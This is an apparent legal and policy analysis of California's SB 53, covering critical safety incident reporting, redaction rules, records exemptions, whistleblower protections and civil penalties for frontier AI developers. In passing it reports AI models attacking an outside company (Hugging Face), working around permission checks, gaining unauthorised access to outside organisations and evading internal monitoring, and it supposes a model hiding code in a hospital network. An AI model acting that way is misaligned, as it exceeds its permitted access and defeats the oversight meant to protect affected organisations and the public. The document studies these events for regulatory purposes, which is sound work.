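No critical safety incident report to Cal OES appears to be publicly known. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but it did not say which ones. Snow's testimony suggests that Cal OES did not expect a report about the attack.

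This does not prove that no company has filed one, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, and the first may show whether it has received any incident reports.

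### Wider and faster reporting

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order directing the Government Operations Agency to gather experts and recommend changes to the law. Among other changes, he asked for a wider definition of a critical safety incident, so that developers would have to report losses of control like the one in July (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). This suggests that the Governor, like Cal OES, thinks the present definition does not cover the attack.

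The panel's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The strongest reason to widen the duty is that the state cannot learn from near misses that developers don't report. Arnold and Llerena point out that the present law has the order backwards, because it requires a report only if a model was deceptive and the risk has increased, and a developer often needs an investigation to establish either. They would require a report when an event is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. Such events would include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures.

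Voluntary disclosure has been incomplete. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to his office. It also exposes companies that report their failures to more scrutiny than those that don't. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". If every major lab has found the problem, that is a reason to require reports from every lab.

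The main argument against wider reporting is that Cal OES could receive so many trivial reports that it misses the serious ones. That risk depends on which incidents lawmakers require companies to report. If OpenAI's 80 incidents had all happened in one year and it had been required to report them, it would have filed fewer than two reports a week. Twelve companies with the same record would file about 18 a week. A small team could read that many short reports, although it could not investigate them all.

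A rule that required a report every time a model got around a restriction would be much worse. If a model worked around permission checks about as often as Mythos 5.1 did inside Anthropic, a company with 10 million outputs a month could have to file nearly 1,000 reports a month, most of them about a model trying to finish a routine task. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test logs found only three cases of unauthorised access to an outside organisation. A duty to report that kind of access would have covered all three cases and the attack on Hugging Face, but not every workaround of a permission check. Lawmakers would also need to cover serious attempts to evade monitoring inside the company, which can be dangerous even if the model never reaches the internet.

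A wider duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they would have to report whatever they found. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some of their reports so that they are not punished for checking. They also propose letting an agency adjust the rules, since some kinds of incident will become too familiar to be worth reporting individually. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law.

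The case for a 48-hour deadline is weaker than the case for a wider definition. Two days after an attack, a developer may still be trying to stop it and may not know which model was responsible. A report filed then will contain less information and is more likely to be wrong. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could be reported on a more relaxed timetable, as long as the state eventually gets the details. Where a quick report would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report later. Lawmakers could combine this with the panel's proposal by requiring a two-line notice within 48 hours and a follow-up report, which is currently optional.

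Under the current definition, a shorter deadline would have changed little in July. It would have moved the report's due date from 5 August to 23 July if the attack was a critical safety incident when OpenAI announced its role. If Cal OES was right about the threshold, no report would have been due under either deadline.

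## What developers and the state may keep from the public

The Act limits what the public can see in three ways. Developers may redact parts of the documents they publish. The reports that the state receives are exempt from public records requests, so if OpenAI had filed a report with Cal OES about the attack on Hugging Face, the public could not have demanded a copy. Officials may also share some of those reports with each other without publishing them.

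| Document | What the public can see | Who else in government may receive it | In a yearly report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework or transparency report | Everything except redactions | No rule on the unredacted text | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Nothing by right | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Yes, anonymised |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Nothing by right | Nobody expressly | No |
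| Covered employee's report | Nothing by right | Same as incident reports | Yes, anonymised |

### Redactions in published documents

Any frontier developer may redact the documents it publishes under section 22757.12. The redaction must be "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or U.S. national security, or to comply with federal or state law, according to the text on GovBuddy.

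Embarrassment and fear of a lawsuit are not permitted grounds for redaction, so a company may not black out a failed safety test just because the result would alarm its customers. The trade secrets a developer withholds must be its own. California generally protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The design of a filter that catches questions about pathogens could qualify, but the filter's existence could not if the company advertises it on its website.

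A developer may find it harder to justify withholding another company's secrets. Suppose a laboratory tests a model under a contract that requires the developer to keep the laboratory's methods confidential. The methods belong to the laboratory, and a contract is not a federal or state law, so the Act may not allow the developer to withhold them. In a law review post, Martinez warns that the Act's transparency duties may endanger trade secrets and expose companies to contractual liability. The developer in this example can probably avoid the problem, because the Act requires it to summarise only the extent of the laboratory's involvement.

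A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A note such as "We removed two paragraphs on how our filters work because attackers could use them" should be enough. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act does not specify when the five years begin. The Act also does not require the developer to restore the text once the danger has passed, so a description of a security flaw could stay redacted indefinitely after the flaw is fixed.

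The duty to explain applies only to redactions. Much of a large developer's transparency report consists of summaries, so the company can often omit a fact instead of redacting it, and readers will not know that anything is missing. A report without redactions may therefore still leave out evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on, but it still drew on nonpublic evidence from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

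### A biological test result

The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several kinds of biological test, including attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests, and "uplift trials", which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

Suppose a large developer runs such a trial under its framework. Twenty volunteers with basic laboratory training use the model to help them plan how to produce a dangerous virus, and twenty others use only the internet. Experts find that the first group gets 14 of 18 critical steps right on average and the second group gets 6. The developer then drafts a system card with all the details of the trial.

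| Passage in the draft | May the developer black it out? | What it must still tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the virus | Probably, for public safety | That it tested help with a dangerous virus |
| The step where the model helped most | Yes, for public safety | That it removed technical details, and why |
| A prompt that got past the filters | Yes, for public safety | That it removed a working prompt, and why |
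| The test questions and scoring key | Perhaps, as trade secrets or for public safety | What kind of test it ran |
| The average scores | Probably not | The scores |
| The conclusion that the model gives novices substantial help | No | The conclusion |

It is hardest to decide whether the developer may withhold the scores. Knowing that one group got 14 steps right does not help anyone make a virus. The developer could argue that the scores would show terrorists which model to use, but that argument would justify hiding almost any alarming result. The developer only has to summarise the results, so it would be safer to leave the exact scores out of the draft and write that volunteers with the model did much better than those without it.

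The ban on misleading statements also applies to a developer's explanation of a redaction. If a developer blacked out its main conclusion about catastrophic risk and wrote that it had removed "proprietary test details", readers would think that only technical information was missing.

### Anthropic's redacted risk reports

Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The Act's redaction rules may not apply to these reports, but the reports show how a developer handles similar choices about what to redact.

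In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The first reason fits the Act's public safety ground. The second is broader than the Act allows, because information can be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret, but it is also stricter, because the Act does not require a developer to weigh a trade secret against the benefit to the public. Readers also can't tell from a general statement like this which reason applies to which passage. The Act requires a justification of "the redaction", which suggests that each one needs its own.

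The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". If the Act required this document, Anthropic would have to state somewhere in it what kind of material the appendix contained, unless even that would do harm.

One redaction in the August 2026 report is more debatable. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare the draft with internal documents, and it published the resulting review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about how well its models are aligned. According to the review, the company could have published an abstracted version, and the public record was "poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The objection would be strong under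 the Act, because removing a whole account is not "necessary" if removing the names and technical details would protect the same interest.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing so many failures, but his favourable view depends on what it left out. He worries that the redacted incident may be worse than the published ones.

An outside reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can partly settle doubts about whether the redactions are justified. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic also gave METR the unredacted version of its later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The Act does not require developers to arrange such a review.

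### Who can challenge a redaction

No agency approves redactions in advance, and readers have no procedure for contesting them. A journalist cannot get the unredacted text through a public records request, because the company keeps it and public records laws cover government agencies.

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. The Act does not specify who must prove that a redaction was necessary. Courts often place that burden on the party that relies on an exception, which here would be the developer. The Act's penalty does not apply to a smaller developer that redacts too much.

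The Attorney General would have to know what a redaction covers to judge it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given him access to unredacted audit reports on request. Developers would have had to keep those reports for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to LegiPlex's summary. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule but gives him no right of access, so he would probably need an investigative subpoena or a tip from an employee.

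Even with a subpoena, the Attorney General may not get the full text of redacted documents quickly. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegation. The Act's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes, so it would not allow OpenAI to withhold text from a subpoena response, though the company may have other legal grounds for doing so.

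### Reports exempt from public records requests

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state or local agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must provide them unless an exemption applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency normally has to remove that part and release the rest.

SB 53 fully exempts critical safety incident reports, reports on the risks of internal use, and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The California Legislature's digest of the bill mistakenly refers to risks from "internet use" where the enacted section has "internal use".

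The state constitution protects public access to government records. According to the same digest, the Legislature can limit that access only if it adopts findings that demonstrate the interest it is protecting and the need to protect it. In section 6 of SB 53, the Legislature found that these reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", but it did not mention trade secrets. The finding is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness that attackers could still use, but a weaker reason to withhold an entire report years after the company has fixed the problem.

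The exemption covers reports but does not clearly cover other records about them. For example, a letter in which a developer sets its own schedule for internal-use summaries is not a report of an assessment, so a journalist could request it and learn how often the company must file. Cal OES might rely on another exemption, but the California constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly.

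A company that reports an event out of caution has less certain protection. The exemption applies to "a report of a critical safety incident", and Cal OES concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not one. If OpenAI had reported it anyway, a requester could have argued that the exemption did not apply. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would discourage companies from reporting in doubtful cases.

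Cal OES's strictest confidentiality rules cover reports about developers' internal use of their models. The agency must take "all necessary precautions" to protect these reports from unauthorised access and to limit them to staff with a specific need to know. That would include the analyst who reviews a summary but not the press office. The summaries may describe an unreleased model and gaps in the monitoring around it, which would interest a foreign intelligence service. Because the rule covers "any reports related to internal use", it may also apply to incident reports about models that a company uses internally.

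Neither the exemption nor the need-to-know rule stops a developer from publishing its own report.

### Sharing within government

Cal OES and the Attorney General may each pass incident reports and employees' reports on to other public bodies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they can still send the report. If a model had attacked a water system, for instance, the case for telling the federal cybersecurity agency would surely outweigh the risk of revealing a trade secret.

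The list of risks to consider does not include revealing the employee's identity. Covered employees may use a hotline, and according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, officials must keep a caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. It is less clear what protects the employee if the Attorney General later sends the report to a legislative committee.

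The provision that lets Cal OES share information does not mention internal-use summaries either. Cal OES could argue that an official outside the agency has a "need to know", but that phrase refers to "personnel", which probably means Cal OES's own staff. If so, Cal OES could receive a summary describing a serious danger and have no clear authority to send it to the Governor.

Victims and foreign governments are not on the list of recipients. If a developer reported that its model hid code in a hospital's network, Cal OES could presumably warn the hospital, but the Act does not expressly let it share the report. A report may also lose some protection from public disclosure once Cal OES shares it, because SB 53 exempts it only from the California Public Records Act. Separate laws, with their own exemptions, govern the records of the Legislature and federal agencies.

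### Yearly reports with few developers

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES and the Attorney General must produce yearly reports with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents and employees' reports they have reviewed. They must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality. The Act does not require the state to publish these yearly reports, but it does not exempt them from records requests.

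Aggregated figures keep each company's information confidential only if enough companies contribute to them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. The true number is probably higher but still small.

Suppose only two companies file incident reports in 2026, and Cal OES publishes the total number of reports, which is five. A company that filed three then knows that the other filed two. If Cal OES adds that one incident involved an attack on an outside company in July, the public could identify the developer.

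Employees are even easier to identify, and they have most reason to fear being identified by their employer. If the Attorney General writes that one person raised concerns about biological testing, a company with four people doing that work can narrow the source to those four. He may have to limit what he publishes to little more than the total number of reports.

Statistical agencies often withhold very small counts for this reason. If Cal OES did the same, its first report might contain no numbers. It could instead describe common causes, such as badly isolated test environments, without describing particular events. A count of zero would be safe to publish and informative, because it would show that Cal OES had reviewed no critical safety incidents in the Act's first year.

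The Act does not require a yearly report on internal-use summaries, so the public will not learn even how many companies submitted them.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The best argument for confidentiality is that some disclosures cannot be undone. A company cannot recall a published jailbreak, and a trade secret is lost once competitors have read it. In his statement to the committee, Wiener wrote that developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Confidentiality may also make companies franker with the state, since an engineer may describe a weakness more fully if only a few officials will read the report.

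That argument is strongest for internal-use assessments, which lawmakers moved from public disclosure to confidential summaries in September 2025, partly to meet the industry's objections. The drawback is that the public may not know that a powerful model exists. In its August report, Anthropic chose to disclose "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company has no plans to release, but another company could report such a model only to Cal OES.

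The same report shows how much a developer can reveal without obvious harm. According to The Next Web, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its account after fixing the problem, partly so that other developers would look for similar ones. A confidential report to Cal OES would have alerted them only if the agency had passed the lesson on.

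Outside experts also need to know what a company did before they can criticise it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an article on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for its higher biological and chemical threshold since at least 28 May 2026. It also suggests that some automated tests may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. Nobody could have made either point if the card had reported only that the level of risk was acceptable.

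Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the state's own work. If Cal OES decides that a reported event does not qualify, or reads a worrying summary and does nothing, the public has almost no way to find out.

The redaction rule strikes a reasonable balance as written, but it is hard to enforce. The complete exemption for incident reports is harder to justify, because most of the danger in publishing them fades once the company has fixed the problem. Lawmakers could let Cal OES withhold a report until then and afterward require it to release a version without technical details or employees' names. Internal-use summaries would need longer protection, since a model's weights may stay valuable to thieves for years.

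## Protection for employees who report dangers

Developers and the state keep so much confidential that employees are often the only people who can tell whether a developer is following the Act. An evaluator knows whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, and an engineer may know that alerts about a misbehaving model went unread for a week. The Act gives no agency the power to inspect a developer, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as empowering public bodies to verify companies' claims. Officials will therefore often need an insider to tell them where to look.

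SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. Every frontier developer, large or small, must follow them, but they protect only "covered employees". Other employees have the older section 1102.5, which protects workers in any industry who report a violation of the law. As LawAI explains, all employees are therefore protected when they report violations of the Act, and covered employees are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of the law.

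### Who is covered

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Coverage therefore depends on a person's duties rather than their job title. LawAI thinks the definition could include either anyone with some responsibility for information security or only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The broader reading seems better because "addressing" is a wide term, and engineers who guard model weights address the risk of theft, which the Labor Code lists as a critical safety incident even when it causes only property damage.

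Under any reading, the Act protects a safety evaluator on the developer's staff who tests whether models evade monitoring. It probably doesn't protect one who only measures political bias, because a biased answer is not a critical safety incident.

A **sales engineer**, who helps customers connect the model to their own software, is probably not covered either. She would have a better argument if her job included screening new customers for signs that they wanted help with weapons. Otherwise she has to rely on section 1102.5. For example, if she learns that twenty customers were using a new frontier model for ordinary work a month before the company published its transparency report, the company has violated the Act and may not punish her for telling the Attorney General. If she reports that the model gave a customer instructions for making a nerve agent, but the company has broken no rule,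 neither section clearly protects her.

Contractors have neither protection because both sections apply only to employees. LawAI notes that developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that he is an employee. An outside laboratory's staff would have more trouble making this argument, because the laboratory employs them.

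The Labor Code does not mention former employees. Someone who loses her job because she reported a danger can sue, since she was an employee when she made the report. If an employee instead resigns in May and reports a danger to the Attorney General in June, the company could sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, arguing that she was no longer a covered employee. She could answer that a contract she signed while employed was unlawful to the extent that it stopped her from making such reports. That answer is weaker if the contract is a separation agreement she signed after her last day.

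| Person | Protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? | Protected for reporting a violation of the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on staff | Yes | Yes |
| Sales engineer | Probably not | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats him as an employee | No, with the same exception |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Unclear | Unclear |

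### What they may report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports that the developer's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, according to the text on GovBuddy.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives correct advice on nine of the ten steps needed to make a nerve agent. She concludes that a novice could kill hundreds of people, and reports this. Experts later find that no novice could complete the tenth step. She is still protected if her conclusion was reasonable given what she knew at the time. But she needs grounds for thinking the harm could reach the Act's threshold of more than 50 victims, and LawAI worries that this requirement will deter people from reporting.

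The $1 billion alternative may be of little use to employees. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without supervision would pose a catastrophic risk, but not obviously a danger to public health or safety. An employee who reported it would be better protected if she could also point to a violation, such as a missing risk assessment that the framework required.

The second subject covers every duty in the Act, including the ban on misleading statements and the duty to report incidents, but it is limited to reports that a developer "has violated" the Act. If executives decide to release a model without a test that their framework requires, an employee who objects before the release may be too early. She could argue that the company has already failed to implement its framework, or that the release would pose a catastrophic danger.

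### More than the developer must report

A developer must report certain incidents to the state, and a large developer must also send summaries of any assessments of internal-use risk. Developers have no general duty to report dangers beyond this. A covered employee, however, can report a danger that has caused no incident and that the company has never assessed.

The Labor Code's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also use "foundation model" where the Act uses "frontier model", so they have no compute threshold. The employer must still be a frontier developer. Suppose such a company distils a small model for biologists, using less than 1% of the threshold compute, and the model gives expert help with pathogens. The company need not publish a transparency report for that model or cover it in its framework, but a covered employee may still report the danger to the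 Attorney General.

The Labor Code's wider treatment of weight theft helps decide which employees are covered, but the Code does not list incidents among the things they may report. A security engineer who reports a theft that cost $10 million is therefore protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the theft poses a danger or involves a violation. The engineer would often have such cause, since a thief with the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards.

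### To whom

Covered employees may report a danger to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They may use the Attorney General's hotline. Luskin and LawAI both find it unclear whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress, so reporting to a federal executive agency or the Attorney General is safer.

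Cal OES is not on the list, which could confuse employees because its portal accepts incident reports from any member of the public. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation there, since Cal OES is a government agency, but an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. The list doesn't cover calls to journalists or posts on social media either, even if the danger is imminent.

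It is also uncertain what an employee would achieve by reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company cannot rely on a gagging clause signed before the Act took effect. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement that effectively barred them from criticising the company.

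The San Francisco Public Press objects that SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks. Its general wording probably covers some of them, because a clause that cancels an employee's shares if she calls the Attorney General is surely meant to prevent the call. A clause that only forbids criticism in the press would not violate this section.

Developers must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights, and the statute lets them choose between two ways of doing so. They can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Or they can send each covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure that all of them acknowledge it. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law-firm alert on Mondaq, instead describes both the posting and the yearly notice as required,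 and for all employees rather than only covered ones. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who is covered, and anyone it sends the notice to could later cite that as evidence that she is covered.

Large frontier developers must also have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for directors to claim after an accident that the warnings never reached them.

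If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law doesn't forbid sharing it. LawAI also points out that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel. It adds that the word "reasonable" might allow the company's own lawyers to run the channel, although their duty is to the company.

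An employee may also use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If a junior engineer misreads a log and sincerely reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server, he has used the channel properly. But if the company works out who he is and dismisses him, it could argue that he has no claim because no reasonable engineer would have made that mistake.

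### If the company retaliates

The Labor Code protections allow employees to sue for themselves, the National Law Review notes, whereas only the Attorney General can seek the Act's civil penalty. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

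For example, an evaluator calls the Attorney General on 3 March and loses her job on 20 March. She produces an email in which her manager complains about the call. The company says it was cutting staff. A February redundancy list with her name on it would be strong evidence for the company, but a critical performance review from 15 March would probably not be enough.

The employee can also ask the court for an injunction while the case continues, such as an order reinstating her. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. Temporary relief may be the most valuable remedy, because winning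 years later does little for someone who has had no salary in the meantime.

Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower who sues can recover damages. LawAI writes that she would be entitled to them, while Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. The section expressly provides only for those two remedies, but makes them cumulative with remedies under other state laws. An employee who reported a violation can therefore also rely on section 1102.5. Luskin points out that California courts already allow claims for wrongful discharge when a firing is contrary to public policy. The dispute matters most for a covered employee who is demoted for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because she may not be able to use either section 1102.5 or a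 wrongful discharge claim.

The Labor Commissioner can also fine a company up to $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower rules. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.002% of a year's sales. Luskin adds that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to keep a dispute out of open court.

### The September amendments

Early drafts protected contractors, board members and all employees. Lawmakers narrowed the protections between 2 and 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists removing contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) criticises the result in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told Winshell that the narrower scope threatened transparency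 and accountability.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. As Wiener told the paper, protection applies "before or after" the harm. The article wrongly claims that, apart from violations and predicted catastrophes, employees can report only incidents that have already killed or injured someone, and its comparison table lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The article confuses the incidents that the law uses to define a covered employee's job with the subjects that employee may report.

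The trade groups made the opposite complaint, arguing in a letter reprinted in the floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025) that existing law already covered AI and that SB 53 needlessly rewrote it for one industry. But section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations, which can make it difficult to use for warnings about danger, as a lawsuit against xAI shows. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026 over his dismissal in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. He links his warnings to future lawbreaking, alleging that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee with his concerns about weapons of mass destruction could rely on the danger itself, if it was specific enough.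 His other concern, discrimination, would not qualify.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise to the Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them "in an unfair way to the companies", and that the sponsors took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. Those worries are a reason to limit where people can take their concerns, but section 1107.1 already does so by protecting reports to officials and within the company. Covered employees' reports are also exempt from public records requests. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a failed safety test would reveal no more to competitors than an employee who did the same.

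Wider protection would not have been unusual. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of danger to even one person. Luskin reports that a proposed federal law would cover contractors and former employees of AI companies.

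## Civil penalties and enforcement by the Attorney General

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for herself, but only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's own penalty. Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code creates that penalty in two sentences. According to the text on GovBuddy, a large frontier developer is liable if it:

1. fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
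2. makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
3. fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires;
4. fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The amount of the civil penalty depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Attorney General has to prove the violation in a civil case, and no agency can impose the penalty as a fine.

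The Act sets the same maximum penalty for a repeat violation as for a first, though a court might set a higher amount within that cap if it thought repetition made the violation more severe. Some summaries of the Act say repeat violations carry penalties of up to $10 million, but that figure does not appear in the enacted text.

### What the penalty covers

Because the law requires a "compliant" document, a developer can be penalized for an incomplete document as well as a missing one. This first ground covers frameworks, transparency reports, justifications for changes to a framework, and the summaries of internal-use risk sent to Cal OES. The third ground covers late incident reports as well as missing ones, because section 22757.13 includes the deadlines. A report filed one day after the 15-day deadline is a violation, though presumably not a severe one.

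A few duties seem to fall outside all four grounds for a civil penalty, even for large developers. Suppose a company destroys the unredacted version of a transparency report after two years, although the Act requires it to keep that version for five. If the company published the report, made no false statement and concealed no incident, the penalty probably does not apply unless its framework promised to keep that version.

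The Act does not explain how to measure severity. California's Unfair Competition Law tells judges to consider the seriousness and number of violations, how long they lasted, whether they were wilful, and how wealthy the defendant is. A judge might use most of these factors, but a company's wealth has no bearing on how severe its violation was. If wealth is excluded, a developer with $300 billion in revenue would owe no more than one with $600 million for leaving out the same test result.

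Section 22757.15 does not mention smaller frontier developers. If a lab with $40 million in revenue concealed a critical safety incident, it would break the law without risking the section's civil penalty, so the Attorney General would have to rely on another statute.

The Act also sets no deadline for bringing a case. California's general rule gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. If that rule applies, a claim over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 could expire in February 2027, unless a court treated the alleged breach as continuing or counted the year from a later date. The state has four years to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

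### How many violations?

The cap on civil penalties applies to each violation, but the Act does not define what counts as a single violation. How violations are counted affects the total penalty more than anything else in the section.

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model with a transparency report that lacks three of the required summaries: the results of its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer publishes a complete report 60 days later.

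| Unit of counting | Calculation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 1 × $1 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Each missing summary | 3 × $1 million | $3 million | 0.6% |
| Each day | 60 × $1 million | $60 million | 12% |
| Each missing summary on each day | 3 × 60 × $1 million | $180 million | 36% |

The text best supports treating an incomplete report as one violation, because section 22757.15 penalises a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document" and the report is a single document. A court could count each missing item separately, since the Act lists the summaries separately. But if it counted a missing report as only one violation, a report with three gaps would incur three times as many violations as no report at all.

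Counting violations by the day has less support. California's legislature has set penalties for each day that a violation continues in other laws, such as the state's hazardous waste law, but not in SB 53. The Attorney General could argue that the duty to publish continues until the developer fulfils it, that courts must construe the Act liberally, and that a single penalty gives a developer little reason to correct a bad report quickly. The last argument is a good one, but a judge could address it by treating a long delay as more severe, within the $1 million cap.

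Under the same reading, a large developer that ignored every publication duty for a year would face a fairly small penalty. If it released three models and assessed internal risks every quarter, it would owe one framework, three transparency reports and four summaries. The maximum penalty for withholding all eight documents would be $8 million.

Misleading statements are harder to count. A company might repeat one false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, which could be one violation or three. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court had to count violations of the state's false advertising law. It counted the people to whom the sellers had made false claims, not the separate claims. That method makes sense when each violation costs $2,500. Under the Act, it would set a maximum penalty of $1 trillion for a false statement that a million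 people had read, so a court would surely count statements instead.

One course of conduct can be grounds for several penalties. The Act has no rule against adding penalties together, so a developer that skips a required test, claims the model passed it, and publishes a defective transparency report could owe up to $3 million if each violation counted once.

### Is $1 million enough?

The statute defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. A single penalty can be at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of that threshold, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue. For developers with more revenue, the maximum penalty is a smaller share.

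A $1 million penalty is tiny for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or $1 million every minute and a half. The revenue figure is reliable because Alphabet is a listed company with audited accounts. Google's status under the Act is slightly less certain because it depends on estimates of how much computing power the company has. Revenue figures for private developers are less reliable because they often come from executives' remarks or unnamed sources, and many are one month's sales multiplied by twelve.

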